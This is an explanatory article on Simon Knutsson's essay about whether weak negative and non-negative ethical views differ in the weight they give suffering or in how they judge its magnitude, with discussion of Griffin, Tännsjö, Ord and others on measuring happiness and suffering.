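# Simon Knutsson on the difference between weak negative and non-negative ethical views

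## What does it mean to give suffering more weight than happiness?

Weak negative views in ethics count both happiness and suffering, but people commonly describe them as giving suffering more weight. They usually describe non-negative views, of which traditional utilitarianism is the best known, as giving the two equal weight. In the essay *What is the difference between weak negative and non-negative ethical views?*, the philosopher Simon Knutsson (2016) argues that these descriptions have a clear meaning if we can compare amounts of happiness and suffering without making a value judgement, but are often misleading if we can't. In that case, someone with a weak negative view and someone with a non-negative view may disagree about how severe a particular case of suffering is, rather than about how much weight to give each unit of it. They may still disagree greatly about what to do, but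 Knutsson thinks philosophers often describe their disagreement wrongly.

Knutsson wrote the essay for his website and dated it 10 June 2016. He has worked as an analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell and part-time for the Center for Reducing Suffering, and he did doctoral research in philosophy at Stockholm University under Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist. His essay broadly follows the classification of negative views in Arrhenius and Bykvist's *Future Generations and Interpersonal Compensations* (1995), a study of the ethics of energy policy.

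### The views

Here, "happiness" roughly means feeling good and "suffering" means feeling bad. Knutsson intends his argument to also cover anything else that might make a life go well or badly for the person living it, such as satisfied and frustrated preferences, achievement or friendship. He considers three kinds of weak negative view.

Weak negative utilitarianism, also called negative-leaning utilitarianism, is the most familiar weak negative view. Knutsson uses "utilitarianism" broadly, for any theory on which only the value of outcomes matters morally and that value depends only on individuals' well-being. The theory must assess well-being impersonally and ignore how evenly it is distributed, but it need not add well-being up. Weak negative consequentialists weigh happiness and suffering as weak negative utilitarians do, but think other things, such as beauty or justice, also make outcomes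 better.

In *Is unhappiness morally more important than happiness?*, James Griffin (1979) wanted a formulation that would be relevant to anyone who gives weight to people's welfare, whether or not they are utilitarians. According to his Weak Negative Doctrine, we have obligations both to promote happiness and to eliminate suffering, but the obligation to promote happiness is weaker. On the rival Positive Doctrine, the two obligations are equally strong. Someone can accept the Weak Negative Doctrine and also believe in rights, equality, or rules that forbid certain acts whatever their consequences.

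Axiology is the theory of what is good, bad and better. In a weak negative axiology, suffering makes a life or a world worse by more than happiness makes it better. This is a claim only about value, so it does not by itself imply anything about what anyone ought to do. Knutsson's examples include G. E. Moore, who thought that pleasure has at most slight intrinsic value and that pain is a great evil.

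Strong negative views count only suffering, so they differ from weak negative views when someone could gain happiness without any added suffering. Arrhenius and Bykvist imagine a woman with a weak heart whose life has gone well. With a new heart, she would have a long future that is free of suffering and happier than her life so far. If only suffering counts, and only experiences matter, it makes no difference whether she gets the heart. Weak negative and non-negative utilitarians agree that she should have it.

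Writers differ on how much extra weight makes a view negative. For Knutsson any extra weight is enough, so the views he calls weak negative range from giving happiness almost no weight to giving it almost as much weight as suffering. Brian Tomasik (2013), who writes on how to reduce suffering, reserves "negative-leaning utilitarianism" for views that give suffering "vastly greater weight". For example, he says it might take millions of years of happy life to outweigh one minute in a brazen bull, a hollow metal statue in which executioners roasted their victims. Toby Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), introduces negative utilitarianism as giving happiness either no weight or "a lot less weight". However, he defines the weak form as requiring only that suffering count for more, which is close to Knutsson's usage.

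Knutsson later seems to have narrowed his use of "weak negative". In a 2024 introduction to suffering-focused ethics, he and Vinding apply the term to views on which positive well-being matters but reducing suffering is generally most important. A view that gives suffering 1.1 times the weight of happiness is weakly negative by the 2016 essay's definition, but probably not by the 2024 one.

### The graph

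Philosophers usually illustrate the difference with a graph, and Knutsson draws five versions of it. The horizontal axis shows the magnitude of one individual's happiness or suffering at one moment, with happiness to the right of zero and suffering to the left. The vertical axis shows value for the world, or how much better or worse the experience makes the outcome as a whole. The slope of the line is the weight a view gives to a unit of happiness or suffering.

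On a non-negative view, the graph is a straight line through zero. Ten units of happiness add as much value as ten units of suffering take away, so an outcome with +10 of happiness and −10 of suffering has a total value of 0.

The simplest weak negative graph is still straight on each side of zero but steeper on the side of suffering. Arrhenius and Bykvist multiply suffering by a number α and happiness by a smaller number β, both above zero, and add the products. With α = 3 and β = 1, the same outcome of 10 units of happiness and 10 of suffering is worth 10 − 30 = −20, and it would take 30 units of happiness, not 10, to bring the total to zero. Only the ratio of α to β matters for ranking outcomes, so weights of 6 and 2 would double every total without changing the order.

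With straight lines, small gains to enough people can always outweigh the suffering of a few, however much extra weight suffering gets. Arrhenius and Bykvist find this unacceptable. One of their cases is a uranium mine that makes the people living beside it ill, while many electricity consumers, who would have good lives anyway, each gain a little. Suppose 100 people near the mine suffer 50 units each and each consumer gains a tenth of a unit. With equal weights, the gains to 50,000 consumers balance the harm. Giving suffering triple weight raises the number needed to 150,000.

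In other versions of the graph, the line bends. In one, each additional unit of happiness adds less value the happier the individual already is, and each additional unit of suffering adds more disvalue the worse she already feels. Happiness and suffering then have no fixed exchange rate.

Another version adds a ceiling, a limit that the value of happiness approaches but never passes. If the ceiling is 100, no happiness that one person feels at one moment can outweigh suffering with a disvalue of 100. Many happy moments or many happy people might still outweigh it, because the graph covers only one individual at one time. Arrhenius and Bykvist, who propose such a ceiling, therefore discount additional happy moments and additional happy lives. For example, the best happy moment in a life could count in full, with the value of the second best multiplied by 0.9, the third best by 0.9², and so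 on. If no moment can be worth more than 10, all the happy moments in a life cannot be worth more than 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. The same discount applied across people caps the value of all good lives at 1,000. Suffering has no cap, so some totals of suffering are too great for any amount of happiness to outweigh.

The last version, a lexical threshold view, follows the steeper straight line until suffering reaches a certain level, where the line drops vertically. On this view, no amount of happiness can outweigh suffering that severe. Knutsson counts it among the weak negative views, since happiness still matters and can outweigh milder suffering. Ord and Tomasik both list threshold views separately.

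### Three conditions

On the common reading of the graph, the horizontal axis shows facts, such as how much someone suffers, and the vertical axis shows value, such as how bad that suffering is. The horizontal axis also needs a unit. One candidate, which goes back at least to Edgeworth in 1881, is the smallest increment of pleasure or displeasure that a person can notice. Knutsson lists three controversial conditions that must hold, whatever the unit, before the graph can show how weak negative and non-negative views differ.

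Giving suffering more weight than happiness first requires that both lie on the same ratio scale. A ratio scale has a true zero, as length does, so "twice as much" has a meaning. An ordinal scale only ranks experiences. An interval scale, such as Celsius temperature, also compares the gaps between them, but its zero is arbitrary, so it cannot show whether someone is happy or unhappy. Arrhenius and Bykvist compare welfare to a set of weights in which some objects weigh less than nothing, so a pleasant moment makes the whole life heavier and an unpleasant one makes it lighter. They admit that it is a big "if" whether welfare behaves like this.

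It also matters that happiness and suffering share one scale. Suppose each had its own ratio scale, with no common unit. Anyone could then restate suffering in units a third of the size, much as one converts metres to feet, without changing the happiness scale. The −10 in the earlier example would become −30, the triple weight would become a weight of one, and the disvalue would still be −30, so the steeper slope would depend only on the choice of units. Knutsson concludes that with separate scales one could draw two separate graphs but could not meaningfully compare their slopes. Neither the equal slopes of the non-negative graph nor the unequal slopes of the others would then be meaningful.

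Measurement must also be free of value judgements. Once people have agreed on what they mean by happiness and suffering, they must be able, in principle, to find out how much of each there is from the facts alone. Someone who thinks suffering matters enormously and someone who thinks it matters no more than happiness would then measure the same amount of suffering in the same person, and disagree only about how much that amount matters. Arrhenius and Bykvist assume this. They treat facts about welfare as empirical, like facts about length, and distinguish the welfare value of a moment from its intrinsic value.

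Finally, happiness and suffering must be comparable between people. The graph doesn't require this, since it covers a single individual, but philosophers apply these views to choices that affect many people. The comparison need not be exact. Arrhenius and Bykvist suggest counting one world as at least as good as another only if it is so under every acceptable way of matching different people's scales. Suppose one person's happiness is 10 units and another's suffering is between 2 and 5 units on the same scale. With equal weights, the outcome is worth between +5 and +8, so it is good. With triple weight on suffering, it is worth between −5 and +4, so it can't be ranked as good or bad. Rough comparisons therefore leave some outcomes unranked, but "triple weight" still has a meaning.

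Knutsson's argument depends on the condition about value judgements. It is second in his list, but he calls it "the third requirement" when he later restates it as a demand for objective, factual measurement. He finds it plausible that the condition fails, because people's values influence what they say about how much suffering or enjoyment someone experiences.

### Where the extra weight enters

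Even if all three conditions hold, "more weight" can mean two different things, which Knutsson separates in an appendix. Something can have value for the world and also value for the individual, which is how good it is for the person who has it. One can therefore split the graph into two steps, from happiness and suffering to the individual's well-being, and from her well-being to the value of the world. Suffering can be given more weight at either step.

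Suppose a person accepts 10 units of suffering for 20 units of happiness, in a choice that affects nobody else. If suffering is three times as bad for her as the same amount of happiness is good for her, her well-being changes by 20 − 30 = −10. If the value of the world follows her well-being, the outcome is also worse by 10.

Now suppose that suffering is only as bad for her as an equal amount of happiness is good, and that it gets triple weight only when we calculate the value of the world from her well-being. The bargain leaves her better off by 10, but the outcome is again worse by 10 because her suffering counts three times. The combined graph is the same in both cases, although in the first she harms herself, and in the second she benefits herself but makes the world worse. Ord directs his main objection to negative utilitarianism at results of the second kind.

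Such results also depend on giving the extra weight to moments rather than to whole lives, a distinction Arrhenius and Bykvist draw. If only lives that contain more suffering than happiness get the triple weight, and her life is happy overall, her bargain counts as an improvement of 10. On such a view, the extra weight never counts against a trade that raises the total within one person's life, but it matters when some people gain at the expense of others whose lives are bad on the whole.

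Other philosophers treat the two steps as separate questions. In *The Value and Significance of Ill-Being*, Christopher Woodard considers first whether equal quantities of goods and bads contribute equally to how well a person's life goes for them, and then whether equal quantities of well-being and ill-being contribute equally to moral value. The thesis *Asymmetries and Ill-Being* defends an asymmetry within an individual's well-being, in which a bad can detract more than its counterpart good adds. Both discussions start from equal quantities or intensities, so they assume that someone can tell when a pleasure and a pain are equal.

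## Can happiness and suffering be compared without a value judgement?

Griffin raised the doubt at the centre of Knutsson's argument in 1979, when he suggested that in many situations a judgement about amounts of happiness and unhappiness is "not independent of, not distinguishable from" a preference. Knutsson (2016) quotes this passage in a companion essay, *Measuring happiness and suffering*, and agrees with it. Suppose a runner thinks that the joy of finishing a marathon is slightly greater than the pain of running it. Perhaps she has only found that she would slightly prefer having both to having neither, and has not measured the two and compared them.

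Griffin concluded that he knew of "no plausible form of the Negative Doctrine". He accepted that inflicting suffering on someone else takes much more benefit to justify, but he preferred to explain this by justice, since one person then bears the burden and another gets the benefit.

In *Asymmetries in Value* (2010), Thomas Hurka considers an objector who goes further than Griffin. The objector holds that calling a pain more intense than a pleasure only means that it is "more evil than the pleasure is good", and that no independent psychological fact makes it more intense. Hurka notes that if the objector is right, the difference between symmetrical and asymmetrical views disappears, because nobody can first find a pleasure and a pain that are equally intense and then ask whether the pain matters more.

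Knutsson "essentially" endorses the objection. He tries to avoid saying that some happiness is greater or smaller than some suffering, and would regard it as partly a value judgement if he did. He is thinking mainly of far-future scenarios and large populations, including wild animals, but he also holds more generally that pleasure and pain don't exist in quantities with enough structure for anyone to add them up.

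A comparison can involve values and still be true. In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit says that the sense in which a pleasure is "greater" than a pain is normative. He means that the nature of the two experiences gives us reason to choose both rather than neither. For instance, a sublime view from a summit might be worth enduring intense cold. Parfit thinks such comparisons are very imprecise, but that our beliefs about them can often be true. Knutsson isn't sure exactly what Parfit means. Parfit's definition seems to rule out saying that a pain is worse for someone than an equal pleasure is good for her, since "equal" already means that the reasons balance. One could still give her suffering extra weight when judging the world as a whole.

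### Counting noticeable steps

Torbjörn Tännsjö, a classical hedonistic utilitarian, thinks value-free measurement is possible in principle, and develops Edgeworth's idea of counting the smallest noticeable increments. Suppose Ann starts from a neutral state and her toothache slowly gets worse. If she can notice 12 successive changes before it reaches its present level, her displeasure is 12 units. Ben can notice 8 improvements between a neutral state and his present enjoyment of dinner, so the total is 8 − 12 = −4. Someone with a weak negative view could agree with Tännsjö about these magnitudes but disagree about their weight, and count Ann's units three times, for a total of 8 − 36 = −28.

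Tännsjö also counts differences that people notice only indirectly. Suppose someone can't tell state A from state B, or B from C, but does notice that C is worse than A. Tännsjö infers that B is slightly worse than A and slightly better than C. So the number of units in Ann's toothache may be greater than the number of changes she notices directly.

In 1982, Lars Bergström thought that counting minimal units seemed the most acceptable method from a strictly utilitarian point of view. Knutsson admires the method's clarity but objects that a fish can't tell anyone when it notices a change. One could still guess how many increments the fish perceives, but he thinks this sounds more like a certain way of conceiving of the fish's welfare than like measuring it. He also doubts that human reports are purely factual, because someone who says that a feeling has become noticeably more unpleasant may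 be judging how much worse it is.

Even a purely factual count of noticeable differences might not measure how severe suffering is. If Adam can perceive twice as many increments of displeasure as Bob, Knutsson doesn't think Adam necessarily suffers twice as severely, since he may just be better at telling experiences apart. Tännsjö replies that classical hedonistic utilitarians willingly accept that people who notice finer differences count for more. He adds that once indirectly noticeable differences are also counted, the theory is biased only against people with "a poor sensibility", and that this is unobjectionable if pleasure and displeasure are what really matter.

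This reply assumes that the number of smallest increments shows how much someone feels, which Knutsson denies. He would be reluctant to say that a mind designed to notice tiny increments would feel vastly greater pleasure and displeasure. Tännsjö calls his proposal a stipulation. A stipulated unit can meet Knutsson's condition, because Knutsson lets people settle what they mean by happiness and suffering before they measure them. But deciding whether the stipulated quantity is the one that matters requires a value judgement. Two people could agree on every count of increments and still disagree about how badly Ann suffers in the sense they care about.

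### Matching by intuition

Jamie Mayerfeld, who believes that suffering is more bad than happiness is good, relies on a looser kind of measurement that he calls vague proportional measurement. For example, hospital patients rate their pain from one to ten, and their answers are useful although nobody can check them exactly. Mayerfeld thinks people can also compare pleasures with pains in this way, and that these comparisons could be right even if nobody can confirm them.

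In *Asymmetries and Ill-Being*, Eric Mathison defends this approach against Hurka's objector. He thinks intensity and value must be different things, because it makes sense to ask whether a pleasure's value rises at the same rate as its intensity. He suggests that people could roughly match pleasures with equally intense unpleasant experiences. For example, the pleasure of a morning coffee might be as intense as the unpleasantness of cough syrup. He also uses Hurka's points that we can make sense of comparing the pain of torture with the pleasure of eating a jelly bean, and that pleasures and pains of comparable intensity take up a similar amount of attention.

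The jelly bean example doesn't settle much, because people with almost any values would agree that the torture is more intense. Weak negative and non-negative views differ on closer cases, such as the coffee and the cough syrup, where the objector can say that calling the two equally intense just expresses how good and bad someone finds them. Attention is a better candidate for a value-free measure, but a dull puzzle can hold someone's attention without giving her much pleasure, and a pain that already makes it impossible to think about anything else can still get worse.

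Mathison himself sees a problem with matching, because he thinks some pains are more intense than any pleasure a human can feel, which leaves nothing to match with the worst suffering. He therefore prefers a test that never compares happiness with suffering. Following Mayerfeld, he asks how many hours of fairly intense suffering would be as bad as one hour of suffering four times as intense. If badness were proportional to intensity, the answer would be four, but Mayerfeld thinks it is far more. Mathison finds no such effect for happiness, since he doesn't think twelve hours of euphoria would be better than a lifetime of mild pleasure. He concludes that the badness of suffering rises faster than its intensity, while the goodness of happiness does not.

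This test could work even if happiness and suffering had separate scales, because changing the units can make a line on the graph steeper but can't bend it. For the same reason, the test can't show that a mild pain is worse than an equally intense pleasure is good. The objector can also repeat her challenge about pain alone, by asking what makes one pain "four times as intense" as another if not a judgement about how much worse it is.

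### Instruments and physical units

Edgeworth imagined a "hedonimeter", an instrument for measuring pleasure. A modern version might be a scanner that reads brain activity. Suppose it records one pattern in Ann, who has toothache, and another in Ben, who is enjoying his dinner. To display −12 for Ann and +8 for Ben, it needs a rule for converting both patterns into amounts on a common scale. Whoever writes the rule must already know which patterns represent equal amounts of suffering and happiness. Bergström calls such proposals "science fiction methods" and points out that they presuppose the answer. Knutsson thinks they could still help people apply a conception of magnitude more consistently, once they have one.

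One could try to avoid this problem by defining the unit physically, so that a pleasure and a pain are equal if producing them takes the same amount of matter or energy. This unit is free of value judgements, and it lets people compare how bad some suffering is with how good the happiness from the same resources would have been. But one brain might turn a given amount of energy into much stronger feelings than another. And if someone finds the suffering from a unit of energy three times as bad as the happiness from another unit is good, we can't tell from the physical unit whether she thinks there is three times as much suffering as happiness or that suffering deserves triple weight.

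Another method is the one researchers use for anxiety and intelligence. They postulate something unobservable, propose a measure of it, and check whether the measure varies as expected with behaviour, circumstances and other measures. Knutsson concedes that this method might yield a measure of happiness and suffering, perhaps even on a ratio scale. He finds the method unattractive because the correct measure, if there is one, might not behave as people expect, and a different measure might be more attractive ethically. He doubts that any available scale is a good basis for moral decisions, though he doesn't rule out every numerical scale.

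The economist Yew-Kwang Ng uses evolutionary fitness to argue that happiness can be measured on a single ratio scale, and so compared and added across people. He defines net happiness as the excess of positive feelings over negative ones. Any such argument must connect fitness to how strongly an animal feels, not only to how strongly its feelings move it to act.

### Comparing people and comparing feelings

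Researchers who use happiness surveys face a different problem, which is whether two people who both answer 6 out of 10 are equally happy. Plant (2020), in *A Happy Possibility About Happiness (And Other Subjective) Scales*, separates this from the question of whether happiness comes in units of intensity. He suggests that respondents want others to understand them, so they take the ends of the scale to be the unhappiest and happiest that anyone actually gets, and space the points evenly. In one study he cites, people marked their height on a line from "very short" to "very tall", and their marks rose almost linearly with their measured height.

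Plant relies on introspection for the claim that happiness comes in units, since he thinks no experiment can test it. He borrows an example from Ng, who considers it coherent to say that a bath of sulphuric acid would feel at least twice as bad as a stubbed toe. The example compares two pains, so it doesn't show that anyone can compare a pain with a pleasure. It also uses the word "bad", and Hurka's objector would say that the comparison is only a judgement of how bad the two pains are.

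Suppose Plant is right about how people answer surveys, and the unhappiest anyone gets is −100 while the happiest is +20. Each point on a scale from 0 to 10 then covers 12 units, so the neutral point is about 8.3 and anyone who answers 5 is at −40. If the happiest anyone gets is +100 instead, each point covers 20 units and an answer of 5 is neutral. In both cases, two people who answer 5 are equally happy, but we can't tell from their answers which case is real. Reports could therefore be comparable between people without showing how pleasure compares with pain. Plant neither argues for nor assumes a ratio scale.

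### How far others accept the premise

Economists are the best-known sceptics, but they are usually discussing preferences and mainly doubt comparisons between people. Ng quotes a textbook as typical: "Today, no one really believes that we can actually measure utils." He says that scepticism about measurement is also very common among sociologists and psychologists who study happiness. Plant, however, reports that psychologists tend to be comfortable treating a one-point change as the same size for everyone. Both could be right, because researchers can calculate with survey answers without believing that the answers measure happiness on a ratio scale.

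Knutsson finds philosophers somewhat more optimistic about measurement than economists. Mayerfeld and Tännsjö both think happiness and suffering can be measured objectively, although they disagree about whether suffering matters more. But the philosopher Bengt Brülde examined the standard theories of well-being and concluded that none makes well-being measurable enough to add up across people, even in principle.

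In *The Sum of Well-Being*, Nebel (2023) asks what it would mean to add well-being. We can add lengths because we can lay rods end to end. Adding well-being would require a similarly natural way of combining lives or parts of lives. One option is to join stretches of life, with zero as the value of a stretch that makes a life neither better nor worse. But then the order of the stretches can't matter, so a life that keeps improving is no better than one with the same parts in reverse. Enough barely worthwhile stretches would also make a life better than a wonderful one of any length. Nebel's other options are also controversial, and he remains unsure whether sums of well-being exist. Even if they do, his scale starts from comparisons of what is at least as good for a person, so it would measure value for the individual, not amounts of happiness and suffering that people could agree on before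 making value judgements.

Some philosophers also question whether pleasure and pain belong on one scale. The Center for Reducing Suffering quotes Adam Shriver, who concludes from neuroscience that they are "two different types of experiences altogether". Klocksiem (2010), in *Pleasure, Desire and Oppositeness*, notes that if pleasure and pain are sensations, it is hard to explain why they are opposites. They might still share a dimension of strength, but anyone who defends measuring them on one scale has to say what that dimension is.

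### Judging without a measure

People can still compare outcomes as wholes without a measure of happiness and suffering. The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart suggested imagining the total consequences of two acts and asking which a benevolent and humane person would prefer, without adding up any happiness. Bergström objects that this isn't utilitarian, because the preferred outcome need not be the one with the most happiness. Knutsson replies that if happiness and suffering don't come in amounts that anyone can add, there is no maximum that the preferred outcome could fall short of. He still thinks some judgements are better than others, because people can gather information, think the outcomes through and try to be consistent.

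Tomasik assigns numbers instead. He considers evidence such as reports from people who have suffered severely and data about the brain, but says he will use the numbers he wants. They partly express how bad or good he finds each experience, and he uses them to calculate a total. The choice of numbers can determine whether the total is positive or negative. Suppose someone assigns −100 to an animal's painful death and +1 to each of the 60 pleasant hours in its life. The total is −40. If she assigns +10 to each hour, it is +500. Knutsson thinks that made-up numbers are perhaps more transparent than an overall judgement. They can also produce a total that surprises the person who chose them, who must then change either the numbers or her overall view.

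Tomasik doesn't believe in moral truths, but he says the magnitudes he assigns to happiness and suffering are objective in a sense: "Just ask me. My answer will be objectively measurable." Knutsson expects this wouldn't satisfy most academic philosophers. They would want to determine how much someone is suffering by looking at facts about her own experiences or choices, rather than a fact about Tomasik.

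## If they cannot, how do the two kinds of view differ?

If people's values affect what they say about how much someone suffers, two people can look at the same sufferer and put her at different points on the horizontal axis of the graph. Knutsson illustrates this with six people. Ann, Ben and Chloe are suffering, Ann the most and Chloe the least. Dan, Erica and Fred are happy, Dan the least and Fred the most. Two judges, one with a non-negative view and one with a weak negative view, know the facts about all six people's mental states and circumstances, and agree on this order. But suppose they assign these magnitudes:

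| | Non-negative judge | Weak negative judge |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | −30 | −90 |
| Ben | −20 | −60 |
| Chloe | −10 | −30 |
| Dan | 10 | 10 |
| Erica | 20 | 20 |
| Fred | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 0 | −120 |

Both judges can count a unit of suffering as exactly as bad as a unit of happiness is good, so they draw the same straight line through zero. But the non-negative judge thinks Dan is as happy as Chloe is miserable, while the weak negative judge thinks Fred is. They would also choose differently if they could either bring Chloe up to neutral or make Dan as happy as Fred. The non-negative judge would help Dan, for a gain of 20 instead of 10, and the weak negative judge would help Chloe, for a gain of 30 instead of 20.

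Knutsson imagines a similar disagreement about a depressed person who is about to commit suicide. Someone with a non-negative view might say that this person's suffering is matched by the happiness of a researcher who makes a discovery she has worked towards all her life. Someone with a weak negative view might reply that it would take much more happiness to match that suffering, perhaps a heroin rush or more happiness than any human has ever felt.

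### Weight or magnitude

A third judge could accept the non-negative judge's numbers but multiply suffering by three. Relieving Chloe would then be worth 3 × 10 = 30 to him, as it is to the weak negative judge, and the two would agree about every choice. In general, suppose an outcome contains amounts of happiness H and suffering S. Someone who multiplies suffering by k values the outcome at H − kS. Someone who thinks there is k times as much suffering, S′ = kS, and gives it no extra weight values the outcome at H − S′, which is the same number. Nobody can tell from their choices alone whether k is a weight or part of the magnitude.

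This also works when the graph is curved. Suppose the disvalue of suffering is S²/10, so that severe suffering counts disproportionately. On the non-negative judge's numbers, Ann's suffering has a disvalue of 90, Ben's 40 and Chloe's 10. A judge who puts Ann at −90, Ben at −40 and Chloe at −10 can reach the same totals with a straight line.

Even given the algebra, there could still be a fact about how much Chloe suffers. If a value-free measure put her at −10, the weak negative judge would be wrong about the magnitude, and the third judge would really be giving suffering triple weight. Tännsjö (2015), in *Utilitarianism or Prioritarianism?*, faces the same issue with prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is. He wants well-being to be an empirical notion, because otherwise our judgments of how badly off people are probably already include any extra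 weight for the badly off.

### When talk of weights is accurate

Knutsson makes an exception for people who believe, as Mayerfeld and Tännsjö do, that happiness and suffering are objectively measurable on one scale. Even if both are wrong about measurement, we can accurately call Mayerfeld's view asymmetric and Tännsjö's symmetric, because those words describe what they think.

Knutsson gives three kinds of case in which talk of weights is often inaccurate. Some people don't believe in this kind of measurement, perhaps because they regard their own statements about magnitudes as value judgements. Others have no conception of what a unit of happiness or suffering is, so they have nothing to give equal or extra weight to. Still others believe in measurement and can say what a unit is, but don't or can't measure in practice. For example, Knutsson doubts that someone who says suffering outweighs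 happiness among wild animals has counted units and weighed them.

The last kind of case is less clear than the others. A utilitarian who believes in units but never manages to count them can still believe that each unit should have equal weight. Talk of weights then accurately describes her principle, as it does Tännsjö's, but not how she reached her judgement about wild animals.

Where talk of weights is inaccurate, Knutsson suggests that people who disagree may differ in temperament or in how they feel about the situations they are considering. He still finds the labels convenient, but he uses them comparatively. One person's view is negative compared to another's if she tends to see happiness and suffering less optimistically when both consider similar facts.

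We can compare the two judges without a value-free scale. In the example, the weak negative judge requires three times as much happiness as the non-negative judge to make up for the same suffering, whatever units they use. But without a value-free scale, we can't say whether the non-negative judge weighs suffering and happiness equally and the weak negative judge gives suffering triple weight, or the non-negative judge gives suffering a third of the weight and the weak negative judge weighs them equally.

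### Is this a problem only for negative views?

Griffin seems to have thought that the difficulty of comparing amounts counted against the Negative Doctrine in particular. Knutsson replies that Griffin showed only that it is unclear how the Weak Negative Doctrine differs from the Positive Doctrine, not that the weak doctrine is implausible. Ord goes further and argues that weak negative utilitarianism appears to be incoherent. He sees no obvious natural unit that would put happiness and suffering on the same scale, so he doesn't know what it could mean for suffering to matter more.

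Knutsson answers that traditional utilitarians need such a unit just as much. To say that a unit of happiness counts for as much as a unit of suffering, one must first be able to compare them without a value judgement. Magnus Vinding, in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"*, similarly asks what it would mean for suffering to matter "as much" as happiness. Simmons, in *The Quantification of 'Happiness'*, concludes that pleasure and pain can't share a scale, and therefore that utilitarianism has two separate components.

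Woodard tries to test the two positions on himself. He imagines that the pleasure of a warm bath is as intense as the pain of being cold to a certain degree, and asks whether adding 30 minutes of each would make his life better or worse. He can't reach a confident answer, and suspects that his judgement of the amounts of pleasure and pain may already reflect how good or bad he finds them. This is a problem for both sides, because finding that the pair made his life worse would support giving extra weight to suffering, while finding that it made no difference would support equal weight.

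Ord thinks classical utilitarians can avoid the problem by using value to define the units. One option is to use moral value, so that a unit of suffering is the amount that is as bad as a unit of happiness is good. A weak negative utilitarian who accepted this definition would have to agree that the units count equally, and Ord concludes that she would just be a classical utilitarian.

But by that definition everyone gives the units equal weight. Someone who thinks it would take millions of years of happy life to outweigh a minute in a brazen bull must say that the minute contains as many units of suffering as those years contain units of happiness. Someone who thinks one happy day would be enough must say the same about that day. Both give the units equal weight, though they disagree enormously about what to do. Traditional utilitarians therefore can't use equal weight to explain how their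 view differs from anyone else's, and Knutsson's claim that the difficulty is equal holds.

The other option is to define the units by how much an experience adds to or takes away from someone's well-being. "Equal weight" is then a substantive claim, because one could hold that a unit of negative well-being makes the world worse by more than a unit of positive well-being makes it better. "Extra weight" is just as substantive, and Ord accepts that weak negative utilitarianism is coherent on this definition, but he objects that it has unacceptable results.

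### Trades that benefit everyone

Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering to gain 10 units of happiness, where the units measure contributions to their own well-being. Everyone would be better off by 5. But if happiness has only a tenth of the moral weight of suffering, the trade's moral value is 10/10 − 5 = −4 per person. Ord says a weak negative utilitarian would have to consider the trade impermissible and preventing it obligatory. Reducing the extra weight doesn't solve the problem. If suffering counts one and a half times as much as happiness, a trade of 5 units of suffering for 6 of happiness benefits everyone by 1, but its moral value is 6 − 7.5 = −1.5 per person.

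Woodard calls this a powerful objection. The implication conflicts with the Pareto principle, which holds that one outcome can't be worse than another if it is better for some people and worse for nobody. He doesn't think the conflict is decisive, since some philosophers accept other claims that violate the principle, such as certain forms of egalitarianism. But egalitarians can say that something besides well-being has changed, whereas in Ord's case the gain in well-being itself makes the outcome worse.

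In a reply to Ord, Knutsson (2016) compares the objection to one that Tännsjö makes against prioritarianism, about a patient whose remaining life would contain 100 more units of happiness than suffering. If it would contain 201 units of happiness and 101 of suffering, and suffering has double moral weight, the total is 201 − 202 = −1, so we should let her die although her life is worth living.

A negative utilitarian can avoid the objection by saying that suffering is worse for the individual than happiness is good for her, as well as being morally worse. The patient's remaining life would then be worth −1 to her too, so saving her wouldn't benefit her. Vinding also takes this position. He thinks Ord overlooks that the horizontal axis could measure felt intensity. If we could compare the intensities of happiness and suffering, which he calls a questionable assumption, we could coherently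 say that suffering of a given intensity is worse for someone than happiness of the same intensity is good.

This answer is easiest to state with value-free magnitudes, which Knutsson doubts exist. Even without them, someone with a weak negative view can reject Ord's description of a particular trade. If he describes it as 5 units of suffering for 10 of happiness, she might describe it as 50 for 10. They would then disagree about whether the trade is good for people, not about whether to do what is good for them.

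She may still have to tell people who want the trade that they are wrong about what is good for them. Knutsson points out that all utilitarians must sometimes do this, unless they define well-being by people's preferences or opinions. The Center for Reducing Suffering critique describes the reverse case, in which people refuse to endure intense suffering for intense pleasure although a classical utilitarian thinks the trade would benefit them. Ord's objection is therefore strongest against someone who defines people's well-being by their preferences and then gives their suffering extra moral weight.

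Knutsson's other way to avoid the objection is to deny that value for an individual exists. There would be facts about what happens in people's brains, and judgements about what we should do, but nothing we did could be worse *for* anyone. This has a serious drawback, because suffering would no longer be bad for the person who suffers. Knutsson says that people would normally adopt either position for independent reasons, and that avoiding Ord's objection is a bonus.

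In *Why I'm (Not) a Negative Utilitarian*, a review of Ord's essay, B. Contestabile (2016) accepts the objection to weighting experiences within a life, but defends giving extra weight to lives that are bad on the whole. Any trade that benefits everyone would then count as an improvement, even for people with bad lives. With triple weight, for example, a trade that raises a life from −20 to −15 raises its moral value from −60 to −45.

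Ord also argues from everyday choices, such as going to the gym, running for a bus to reach the theatre on time, or watching the end of a film while hungry. Knutsson doubts that these trade suffering for happiness, since they may involve no suffering or may prevent worse feelings later. He offers a clearer example of such a trade, in which someone lets a medical company pay to make her ill for a day and spends the money on champagne instead of a decent sparkling wine. He finds it reasonable to call that imprudent.

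### Suffering that no happiness can outweigh

Knutsson redraws three of his five graphs with the same slope, leaving out the one with a ceiling and the one for the lexical threshold view, on which no amount of happiness can outweigh certain suffering. Suppose someone believes that no number of happy people could make up for one person's torture. To draw the straight line, she must put the torture at some finite point, such as −1 trillion. If each happy person adds 10, just over 100 billion of them would outweigh it. Judging the torture to be worse only raises the number of people needed. She therefore can't express her view by changing the magnitudes, as long as they are finite numbers that we add across people.

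Lexical threshold views don't seem to need a common scale either. Knutsson says one could point to some suffering and say that no happiness can counterbalance it, without knowing how many units of either there are. Similarly, we don't need to measure suffering and heat on one scale to say that no amount of heat could outweigh certain suffering. People can therefore disagree about whether enough happiness could outweigh a particular case of torture, even if they can't measure either.

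Ord argues that lexical thresholds imply a strange discontinuity. A long series of pains could run from agony down to a pinprick, with each barely different from the next. If there are 100 steps and each step up makes the pain at most twice as bad, agony is at most 2¹⁰⁰ times as bad as a pinprick. That number is enormous but finite, so if some happiness can outweigh a pinprick, enough happiness can outweigh agony. Ord thinks that avoiding this conclusion requires accepting something odd, such as a tiny increase in intensity that makes suffering infinitely worse.

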